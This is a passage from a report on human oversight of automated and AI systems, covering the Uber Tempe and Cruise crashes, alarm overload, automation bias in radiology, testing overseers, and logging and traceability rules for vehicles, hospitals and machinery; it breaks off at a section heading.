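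Some cars give far less warning. In road tests of two vehicles, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* recorded takeover requests that came 0.47 and 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane. The average driver needs about five times as long. With so little warning, only a driver who is already watching the road can prevent an accident, so the manufacturer should not count the warning as a safeguard.

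### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat was there solely to watch the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

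| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", discarding her earlier positions each time | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside its path | Still looking down |
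| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes for a second, to avoid reacting to false alarms | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the collision, with a clear view of the pedestrian 74 metres ahead. It needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking.

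She therefore had a clear view, enough time and every control in the car. Her three weeks of training had covered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. But she had completed this route 73 times with the ADS driving, and the fleet had completed it about 50,000 times. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down 34% of the time, including for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

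The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer. Uber should therefore have expected its operators' attention to lapse, although this does not excuse watching television at the wheel.

Uber had instead removed a safeguard against such lapses. Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. The company then installed a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. If two people each look away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both are looking away at the same time about 12% of the time. The benefit of a second person may be smaller than this suggests, because each may rely on the other to watch.

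Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it overstates the system's performance, but a second automatic braking system would probably have been a better backup than a person with nothing to do.

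Arizona prosecuted the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or managers. This case shows that prosecutors can hold the overseer responsible even when investigators also blame the company.

### Too many alarms

A control-room operator can have the opposite problem of far too much happening. EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, suggests that in normal operation an operator can cope with an average of one alarm every ten minutes, and that more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. After something goes wrong, fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes should be manageable, while more than 100 is excessive.

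On 24 July 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant about five hours earlier. A valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that there were too many alarms and that they were badly prioritised. The screens also gave the operators no good overview of the process.

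The operators had information about what was going wrong, but they could not pick it out. At the Milford Haven alarm rate, the operator in the earlier reactor example would receive 250 other alarms in the ten minutes before the automatic shutdown, so those ten minutes would be of very little use.

AI can filter alarms, but it can also add to them. A model that checks 500 sensor readings every minute and wrongly flags only one in 1,000 produces five false alarms every ten minutes, which exceeds the guide's limit of one for normal running. To stay within that limit, the model could wrongly flag no more than one reading in 5,000, and that leaves no room for real alarms. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of alerts per shift as well as the percentage of correct ones.

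### Following a wrong suggestion

Radiologists have more time than drivers and fewer interruptions than the Milford Haven operators, but they can still be misled. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), the experiment that the EDPS cites. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale and told them that an AI system had suggested a category for each, though the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

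| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group classified fewer than half of the misleading cases correctly. So a hospital should not assume that a senior radiologist's signature protects patients from the software's errors.

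The experiment included only five very experienced readers, and the readers were not working with real patients. No group read the images without suggestions, so the results can't show whether the software would help or harm overall. Choosing the wrong BI-RADS category is not the same as missing a cancer. In the MASAI trial, radiologists using real software found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, so automation bias can coexist with better results on average. Automation bias matters most when a hospital claims that the radiologist will catch the software's mistakes.

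The error rate of 30% was also much higher than a hospital would accept. So many bad suggestions could make the result look worse than normal practice, but they could also have made the radiologists more careful. If real software is wrong once in 100 images, radiologists will have even less reason to doubt it.

### Losing the skill

Automation bias affects decisions while the machine is giving advice. If skills fade as Bainbridge argued, a further problem should appear when the advice stops. Budzyń and colleagues looked for it in a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres that had started using AI to spot polyps. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

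The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have come to rely on the software to direct their attention, but nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, and other things changed. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Loss of skill alone also doesn't explain why the detection rate with AI was only about 25%, lower than the rate without it in the earlier period.

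The study gives hospitals good reason to measure how well their doctors perform without AI, but it does not prove that AI caused the decline. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to use AI regularly or not at all, then compare how both groups perform without it. Three months is a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have lost the habit of searching carefully, which could be easier to restore.

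### Measures that may help

Driver monitoring is the most direct check on attention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB wrote that these changes begin to address the company's failings. They make it much harder for a driver to watch television unnoticed, but the camera tracks only where drivers look, so it can't confirm that they are paying attention.

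Drivers also adapt to monitoring. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that people using Tesla's Autopilot quickly learned to respond to its reminders in time, and spent more time on other activities. Regulation No. 157 requires less, because drivers using the systems it covers don't have to watch the road. The car checks for signs such as blinking or head movements to confirm that the driver is available, but these signs don't show that the driver could take over well.

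There is better evidence for using planted test cases to measure performance. Airport scanners already insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices. The rarity of the test cases matters because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Evans and colleagues found a similar gap in 2013 among specialists reading mammograms. They missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the cases had cancer, and 30% when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary work.

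A classroom test full of errors will therefore make overseers look better than they are. Planting a few cases a day may also keep people alert, but this is less certain. A hospital must keep planted results out of patients' records, and a factory must not create a real hazard to test its staff.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer reduces automation bias, but it can also make people less likely to accept correct answers. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists use AI to read X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that making users think before accepting an answer reduced over-reliance, although participants liked those designs least. The method suits cases where the person is good at the task without AI and missing an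 AI error would be serious. It also takes longer, which uses up some of the time the software was meant to save.

Shorter shifts help with monotonous watching. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, prompted by the work of wartime radar operators, showed that detection fell within half an hour and that regular breaks prevented the decline. European rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review. But a 2016 trial by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, covering nearly 1.2 million women in English breast screening, found no fall in cancer detection as readers worked through a batch of mammograms. A hospital can't assume that more breaks will solve a problem caused by trust in the software.

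Training works better when it includes failures by the software. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated plant with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses during training checked the software more carefully afterwards, though not always carefully enough. General instruction about AI seems less effective. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's help. Those given some deliberately wrong advice scored about 14 percentage points lower than those given only correct advice.

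The sensible precaution against skill loss is regular practice without the AI, as pilots practise flying by hand. There is little direct evidence on how much practice clinicians would need, but a hospital can at least measure each doctor's unaided performance before introducing the software and every few months afterwards.

### Judging an oversight post

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing an oversight arrangement. Users describe the task and its risks, the AI's known ways of failing, and the skills and authority of the people involved. They then describe how each overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. The researchers filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring example revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

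The template is good at exposing gaps like this, but it sets no pass mark, and the four trials did not test whether completing it prevents harm. An organisation can add that test with the following procedure:

1. **State the claim.** Name one error and how often the person must catch it. "The remote assistant will correctly identify 98% of school buses with active signals" is a claim that someone can test, while "a human supervises the vehicle" is not.
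2. **Fill in the template for that error.** Include people who do the job on ordinary shifts. Record what the overseer sees if the AI is wrong, and who can authorise a stop at 3 a.m.
3. **Measure the time available.** Start when the sign of trouble becomes visible and end at the last moment when acting would still help. Compare this with the slowest responders at the busiest time, not with the average person.
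4. **Plant failures in normal work.** Make them as rare and unexpected as practicable. For the school bus, the company could send assistants recorded scenes among their real requests.
5. **Compare the result with the claim, allowing for chance.** To show with 95% confidence that assistants are wrong less than 2% of the time, the company needs 149 test scenes without a mistake. For an operator who may miss one alarm in ten, 29 alarms without a miss are enough.
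6. **Repeat the test** after a major software update, a cut in staff or a long period without incidents. Include some work without the AI to check that the overseer can still do it.

A small clinic may not be able to test each radiologist 149 times, but it can pool results across its radiologists or join other hospitals that use the same software. If it can't collect enough evidence, it should make a smaller claim.

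### When a person cannot provide the safety claimed

Sometimes no amount of training or redesign will make the post work. An organisation should conclude that a person can't provide the claimed protection in any of these situations:

- Harm occurs before a slow but competent person could respond, as when a robot arm reaches a worker in half a second.
- The overseer's only information comes from the model that has failed, as on a screen that shows only the people the model has detected.
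- The overseer is no better than the AI at recognising the error, and has no extra information such as a patient's history.
- The claim exceeds what people achieve in tests. HSE's usual assumption that an operator misses one alarm in ten can't support a claim of one in 1,000.
- Keeping the system safe requires someone to watch for hours for an event that almost never happens, with no independent alarm to alert them.
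- Managers will not accept the delays and false stops that come with real authority to intervene.

The organisation then needs another form of protection. It can add an independent sensor or automatic brake, reduce the speed, limit the AI to cases where a mistake does little damage, or not use it at all. The person may still be valuable for other work, such as helping passengers, investigating near misses or noticing that a model is getting worse over several months.

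If an overseer has no realistic chance of catching an error, the organisation should calculate safety as if the overseer will not catch it. It should also remove that duty from the job description, so that nobody has to answer for an accident they could not realistically have prevented.

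## Recording what the system and the people did

To judge whether an overseer could have prevented an accident, an investigator needs a record of what the system and the person each did beforehand. When a vehicle has no human driver, the automated driving system may hold the only record of a crash, as SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) points out.

### The questions a record has to answer

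After an incident like the one with the Austin school bus, an investigator would ask:

- Who or what was in control?
- What did the sensors pick up, and how did the software interpret it?
- Which software version was running?
- What did the system ask or advise, and what appeared on the person's screen?
- What did the person do, and when?

In all three industries, the record has to contain at least the control state, the input, the software's interpretation of it, the software version, the message, the display and the human response, all timestamped by synchronized clocks.

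Recording the display is easy to forget because it is often on a different computer from everything else. In Austin, the reply "No" shows that the remote assistant was wrong, but only the image on the screen can show whether the stop arms were visible.

Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash in Tempe second by second because the software had logged each change in how it classified the pedestrian. Some newer systems use a single AI model for the whole driving task and may have no such intermediate interpretations to log. Japan warned the UN working group in October 2026 that these systems are hard to analyse after an accident and that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A company that uses one should keep the raw sensor data and the exact version of the model so that engineers can at least try to replay the event.

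### Crash recorders and the DSSAD

Many cars already have an event data recorder (EDR), which stores speed, braking and similar data from just before and during a crash. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021) requires the EDR to record when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, when an airbag or similar restraint fires, or when a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates. The EDR has room for at least three events. It stores no sound or video, and the regulation leaves out the date, time, location and driver.

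These triggers can miss a collision with a pedestrian. If a car weighing 1,800 kg hits a person weighing 75 kg at 40 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 1.6 km/h. Full braking slows it by roughly another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds, so the total is below the threshold. Unless an airbag or pop-up bonnet deploys and triggers it, the EDR may store nothing.

The data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) is meant to fill this gap. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes two kinds of data. Time-stamped flags record events such as a takeover request, an emergency manoeuvre, a collision or a severe fault, and whether the ADS was in control. Some events, such as a collision, also trigger a more detailed recording, called time-series data, which samples the same quantities repeatedly.

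UN Regulation No. 185 contains the rules on data storage systems for automated driving (DSSAD) for the new generation of automated vehicles. UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* lists flags that record when the automated driving system is switched on or off, when it leaves the conditions it was designed for and when it makes a fallback response. The time-series data cover the vehicle's motion and sensor information. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a correction to the draft regulation, made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. In the Tempe crash, the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so this window would have covered the whole time from detection to impact.

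The data can be stored in the vehicle or elsewhere, but UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires an interface that follows a publicly available standard. A user with access to manual controls must be able to see on the vehicle's display when the ADS was on or off, although data protection rules may restrict the exact times.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party agreed that the DSSAD's main purpose is to monitor safety and show when the ADS was in control, not to settle liability. People will use it for liability anyway. Chen and Hynd suggest that a record of the ADS being in control would establish the liability of the manufacturer or, in Britain, of the authorised self-driving entity. That goes a little too far, because the flags show only whether the ADS was in control, not whether it was at fault, and another driver may have caused the crash.

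### The EU's and Germany's lists

The European Commission has its own list for driverless vehicles, in the 2022 approval rules. It contains 17 occurrences:

- switching the ADS on or off
- a request to the remote operator, and any request or input from the operator
- the start and end of emergency operation, a detected collision, a trigger of the EDR, the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre and the resulting stop
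- a failure of the ADS or the vehicle
- the start, end or abandonment of a lane change, and the start and end of deliberately crossing a lane marking.

For each event, the vehicle stores the type, the reason where appropriate, the date, the position, the time and the software version. The data must survive a crash and remain readable without the main power supply. But the list includes neither speed nor images, and an operator's reply of "No" could be recorded only as a flag, without the word itself.

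The Commission recommends room for 2,500 timestamps, to cover six months of use. That is about 14 a day, which is plenty for a private car. A taxi that drives 20 hours a day and sends 1.5 help requests an hour, the rate assumed earlier for Waymo's fleet, produces 60 timestamps a day from requests and replies alone. Its memory would be full after six weeks and the oldest entries would then be overwritten, so a taxi operator should copy the data off the vehicle regularly.

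Germany's Road Traffic Act is stronger on what remote staff did. For driverless vehicles, the keeper must store 13 kinds of data, including:

- the vehicle's identity, position, speed and acceleration
- when the ADS was on, and when the technical supervisor approved a manoeuvre
- system monitoring data, with the software version
- weather and surroundings
- connection quality, such as delay and bandwidth
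- the state of the safety systems, and what set them off
- commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside.

The keeper must store these data when the supervisor intervenes, when there is a crash or near miss, when the vehicle swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, and when something malfunctions. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can demand the data to check that the vehicle operates safely. Someone with a legal claim after an accident can demand the data they need to pursue it.

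A recorder triggered only by a collision would have kept no images of the Austin incident. Under the German list, the reply would probably have been stored, because the list includes a supervisor's intervention as a reason to store data. But the list doesn't require camera images, so the best rule would combine the German triggers with the UN's requirement for images.

### What hospitals keep and what they lose

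Suppose one radiologist, using software, reads a woman's mammogram as clear, and 20 months later she learns that she has breast cancer. The hospital still has the image and the signed report, but these do not show whether the software marked the tumour and the radiologist dismissed the mark, the software missed the tumour and the radiologist trusted the low score, or the marks never loaded. The hospital would need to review the radiologist's work in the first case, review the software in the second and repair the network in the third.

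To distinguish them, the hospital would need to keep:

- the image exactly as the software received it
- the software's version and settings, such as the threshold for a high-risk score
- its score and marks
- what the radiologist saw, and whether it appeared before or after their own first reading
- the radiologist's decision, any change to it and ideally the reason.

The first three are technically easy to record. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has fields for an algorithm's name and version, and a score takes up almost no space compared with the image. But software may show its marks in a separate viewer that never sends them to the archive. The order in which things appeared on screen is harder to capture, because the viewer, the software and the reporting system often come from different suppliers.

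Running the old image through the software again can recover the score, but only if the manufacturer still has the version that produced it and the hospital knows which settings it used.

Device law does little to close these gaps. The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives devices a unique identifier, which for software also distinguishes versions. Hospitals have to record it only for the highest-risk implants, unless their country requires more. Neither the regulation nor US device law has a general rule that hospitals must keep each output of their software. US rules require clinics to keep mammogram images and reports for at least five years, or ten if the patient has no later mammograms there, but don't cover the software's marks.

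### What a factory has to log

From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require two logs. One records interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale, and the machine must be able to keep it for five years after each upload. The other records the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour, and its data must be kept for one year after collection. Both logs serve only to show national authorities that the machine complies with the regulation.

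Elsewhere, the regulation uses "intervention" for changes to a machine's software or hardware, so a manufacturer could argue that the log doesn't have to include a worker pressing the emergency stop. The machine may also lack the second log if the supplier froze the model before installation. A factory should therefore require in the purchase contract that the machine log every stop, override and bypass.

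If a robot cell saves an image only when the camera's model detects a person, it will have no image of a person the model missed. The trigger for saving has to come from something independent of the model, such as the laser scanner, a bumper or the emergency stop. The controller can hold the last minute of video in temporary memory and save it when any of these is activated.

Most process plants already store sensor readings and valve positions in a database called a historian. When an AI controls the process, the plant should also store both the setting the AI chose and the setting that was left after the conventional program reduced it. An engineer who sees only that a valve reached its limit can't tell whether the AI chose that position or a far more dangerous one.

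### Logs under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life. The events must help people identify risks, monitor the product after sale and monitor its operation. Providers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26(6)) must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

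None of these Articles lists the fields that mammogram software must log. Article 12 has such a list only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must identify the people who verified the result, and recording which radiologist made a decision would be just as useful.

If the software runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may have no logs "under its control" and will depend on the manufacturer when something goes wrong. The hospital should ask for its own copy of the logs.

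| Record | Who holds it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Crash data in an EDR | Vehicle | Until retrieved or overwritten; locked after an airbag fires |
| Event flags, EU driverless vehicles | Vehicle | Room for six months of use recommended |
| Control changes, German cars with a fallback user | Vehicle | Six months; three years after an accident |
| Sensor data from before a collision, California driverless cars | Manufacturer | Three years |
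| High-risk AI logs, EU | Provider and deployer | At least six months |
| Mammograms, US | Clinic | At least five or ten years |
| X-ray images of adults, Germany | Hospital or practice | Ten years |
| Interventions and safety software versions, EU machinery | Not specified | Five years after each upload |
| Safety decisions, EU self-evolving machinery | Not specified | One year |

The legal minimum of six months is too short for breast-screening logs. A hospital that kept them only that long would have deleted them before many interval cancers, like those counted in the MASAI trial, were found. An injured person normally has three years to sue under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, starting when they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. It would make more sense to keep the software's output for as long as the image. A factory can delete most data from uneventful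 operation much sooner, because an injury from a robot arm is obvious at once.

### A sample record

This record is invented but follows the kind of event that happened in Austin. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 13:55:02.10 | ADS on since 13:31:40; nobody in the vehicle | Who was in control? |
| 13:55:02.10 | Driving software 8.4.2; map of 30 November; assistant's console 3.1 | Which version ran? |
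| 13:55:02.10 | Stationary bus ahead; signals active, 90% likely; camera images saved | What did the system sense? |
| 13:55:02.40 | Request 5531: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" | What did it ask? |
| 13:55:03.05 | Console shows front camera image, 0.3 seconds old; copy of the screen saved | What could the person see? |
| 13:55:06.85 | Assistant 0417 replies "No" | What did the person do? |
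| 13:55:07.10 | Vehicle receives the reply and treats signals as inactive | How did the system use the answer? |
| 13:55:07.30 | Vehicle moves off; reaches 12 mph | What happened next? |
| 13:55:20.00 | Clocks of vehicle and console differ by 0.04 seconds; record sealed | Can an investigator trust the record? |

The assistant looked at the screen for 3.8 seconds before replying. If the saved image shows the stop arms clearly, the investigator will look at the assistant's training and workload, but the fault is in the console if the image cuts them off. The record also shows that the vehicle discarded an estimate of 90% because of a single reply, as it was designed to do.

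The EU's list would cover the control state, the vehicle's software version, and the fact that a request and a reply took place. It would not require the estimate or a copy of the screen. It also allows each timestamp to be wrong by a second. If the console's clock had the same tolerance and the two errors went in opposite directions, the 3.8 seconds could appear as 1.8 or 5.8. From the 1.8-second figure, the investigator might wrongly conclude that the assistant had barely looked.

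### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

An investigator could answer most questions from the car's data, which showed both what the sensors had captured and how the software had interpreted it. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision on the side of the car and so had tried to leave the traffic lane. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked her.

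Cruise passed on a much less complete record. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, reported in January 2024 that within minutes, the car had sent the company a 14-second video that ended before the dragging. Staff obtained a longer video overnight. In meetings the next day they tried to play it to regulators, but connection problems interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and received the rest ten days later. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

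Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The company paid civil penalties of $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. These sums were small for General Motors, and losing the permits cost Cruise far more. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

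The crash is also a good test of recording rules. California's law required sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision but set no minimum for the period afterwards, when the dragging happened. The UN's window would have captured more of the dragging, though perhaps not all of it. Moving 6 metres from a standstill to a standstill, with a top speed of 7 mph, takes about four seconds. If the impact is the only trigger, the images will cover the whole movement only if the car sets off again within about three seconds. Recording should continue until the car has come to its final stop and a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath. In September 2026 Britain asked what a vehicle should record after it has brought itself to a stop, and the working group has not yet decided.

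### Bystanders, staff and storage

A driverless taxi films everyone it passes. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that US police had obtained footage from Waymo and Cruise cars while investigating crimes unrelated to the vehicles. Saving video only around triggers reduces this problem and the cost of storage. As a rough example, ten cameras that each produce 5 megabits a second generate 450 gigabytes in a 20-hour day, while twenty 14-second clips from all ten cameras take up less than 2 gigabytes. However, an event that nobody defined as a trigger leaves no video.

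Overseers have more reason to worry about recording than bystanders do, because it covers their work all day. An employer can use the same data to identify a confusing screen and to rank assistants by speed, and people who expect punishment for slow replies will reply faster and look less carefully. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

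A company can limit the harm by storing a code instead of a name, as in the sample record, and letting only an investigation team look up whose code it is. Complete anonymity would defeat the purpose, because an investigator has to be able to interview the person. Aviation's most sensitive recordings get stricter protection: US law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice recordings, although the agency can publish the relevant parts of a transcript.

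### Who controls the evidence

Tampering is the easiest of these risks to reduce. Software can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the contents of a file, and any change to the file produces a different hash. If the company sends the hash to an outside body within minutes of an event, that body can detect whether the company later alters the record. The EU's vehicle rules require "adequate protection against manipulation" but let the manufacturer choose the method.

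Cruise, the company under investigation, held the only complete copy of its data and chose what to describe. A hash would not have helped, because Cruise never altered the data. The Washington Post reported a similar problem in August 2025, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla said it did not have key data from the car, but an expert for the victims' side then recovered the data from one of the car's chips.

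Ownership rules can leave records with the company that runs or supplies the system. Under a US law of 2015, the data in an event data recorder belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, which protects a private driver from the manufacturer. But a driverless taxi usually belongs to the company that runs it. Hospital patients can normally ask for their own records, but software output that was never added to those records may remain with the supplier.

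Outside evidence, such as video from the cameras on the school bus in Austin, helps when it exists. For serious events, regulators would do better to require that the complete record go automatically to an independent custodian, such as the accident investigator, before anyone at the company has edited or summarised it. Companies will object that sensor data contain trade secrets and images of strangers. These are good reasons to restrict who may open the file, but they don't justify leaving the only copy with the company.

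## Recording how the system was built, approved and changed

An investigator can see from the full sensor log of a crash that the car misread the scene. Finding out why the company put the car on the road requires process traceability, which depends on a development file that records the risks the designers identified, what they did about them, how they tested those measures and who approved the result.

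### One hazard from start to finish

The table traces an invented hazard for a driverless taxi. At 30 mph on a wet road, the taxi needs about 29 metres to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. Its designers therefore want it to detect people from 40 metres away.

| Link | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-12: at night, the taxi fails to detect a wheelchair user crossing the road |
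| Safety requirement | R-31: detect wheelchair users at 40 metres, missing fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Design choice | D-8: cameras and laser sensors; either can trigger braking |
| Training data | Dataset 14: 6,000 night scenes with wheelchair users |
| Test | T-207: 3,000 night approaches that the model never saw in training |
| Result | No misses |
| Approval | Safety manager signs release 8.4 on 3 March |
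| Field report | F-88: taxi brakes late for a handcycle, a low cycle with hand pedals; no collision |
| Change | H-12 and R-31 now cover handcycles; new dataset and test; release 8.5 |

Each entry cites the number of the one before it, so an engineer who receives F-88 can work backwards. The test was large enough (3,000 approaches without a miss are just enough to support the claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence), and the dataset met its specification. But the hazard entry mentioned only wheelchairs, so the mistake happened at the first step. If the specification had asked for handcycles and the dataset had contained none, the company would instead need to look at how it checks its data.

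For vehicles, ISO 26262 encourages developers to map requirements to tests in this way, according to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026). Medicine and industry have the same chain under other names. For medical devices, ISO 14971 covers risk management and IEC 62304 covers software development.

| Driverless taxi | Medical device | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Hazard and hazardous situation | Hazard |
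| Safety requirement | Risk control measure | Safety function with a required SIL or performance level |
| Test and result | Verification; clinical evaluation | Validation |
| Safety case | Risk management file | Technical documentation |
| Type approval | FDA authorisation or EU certificate | Manufacturer's declaration, sometimes after outside assessment |
| In-service report | Vigilance report | Incident or near-miss report |
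| Software update | Change control | Modification |

Regulators receive some of this chain of records. The European Commission's application form for driverless vehicles has an entry where the manufacturer describes the conditions that trigger a request to a remote operator. Someone investigating a case like the Austin school bus could start from that entry, but US federal law requires no such application.

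### Why machine learning breaks the chain

In a conventional shut-off program, an engineer can point to the instruction that closes the valve at 11 bar. A reviewer can read it, test it just above and below the limit, and see what else depends on it. A neural network's ability to detect pedestrians comes from millions of numerical weights that training adjusts together, so no line of code implements it.

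IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to trace a hazardous situation to a part of the software, then to a specific cause in that part, then to a control, and finally to proof that the control works. With a neural network, the manufacturer can trace the hazardous situation to the model but usually can't identify the specific cause inside it.

The requirement is also incomplete, because nobody can write down everything a pedestrian might look like. In practice, the training examples define what counts as one. The taxi's model uses the same weights to recognise different things, so retraining it to recognise handcycles could make it worse at recognising wheelchairs in rain. The developer therefore has to test everything again after retraining, whereas a programmer who changes one instruction can often retest only the functions that depend on it.

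### What developers record instead

Developers can't trace a requirement into the model, so they trace it into the data and the tests. A UN working group on AI in vehicles plans to describe data as "a safety-relevant engineering artefact" in its reference document, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In practice, this tracing involves four kinds of record.

A **data specification** lists what the training and test data must contain. AMLAS, the University of York's 2021 guidance on machine learning, uses relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance as criteria for the data. For the taxi, complete data would include enough examples of wheelchair users in every kind of light and weather in which it operates.

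A **dataset version** is a frozen copy of the data with its own number, the labelling instructions and a list of what changed. Without it, nobody can tell whether a test image was also in the training data, which would inflate the test result.

A **coverage argument** explains why the tests represent the real world. Six kinds of road user, four light levels, four kinds of weather and five speeds make 480 combinations. Testing each with 3,000 approaches would take 1.44 million approaches, so the developer will normally test the most dangerous combinations fully and argue that the others are similar enough to them. An assessor should concentrate on the categories themselves, because a road user missing from the list, like the handcyclist, isn't in any of the 480 combinations.

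**Performance by subgroup** shows failures that are not visible in an average. Suppose mammogram software finds 950 of 1,000 cancers, but only 30 of the 50 in women with breast implants. Its sensitivity is 95% overall but 60% for those women. With only 50 cases, the true figure for them could be between about 45% and 74%, so the manufacturer would need more cases to judge how serious the problem is.

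ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a provisional specification and not yet a full standard, brings these records together for vehicles. Developers derive requirements for the AI component from those for the whole vehicle, specify and check the datasets, analyse the model's errors and build an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Medical manufacturers have no exact equivalent, and IEC 62304, which dates from 2006, was not written with training data in mind. Manufacturers therefore usually put datasets under the same version control as code and list data problems, such as too few women with implants, as causes of harm under ISO 14971.

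AI now also writes some of the ordinary code around the model. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners. One, at an airline crew-planning supplier, put AI's share of production code at 22%. The paper also cites a concern that AI produces code faster than people can review it. The file should therefore record which tool wrote a safety-related piece of code and which person reviewed it, because otherwise the approval signature may cover code that nobody has read.

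### Safety cases and safety management systems

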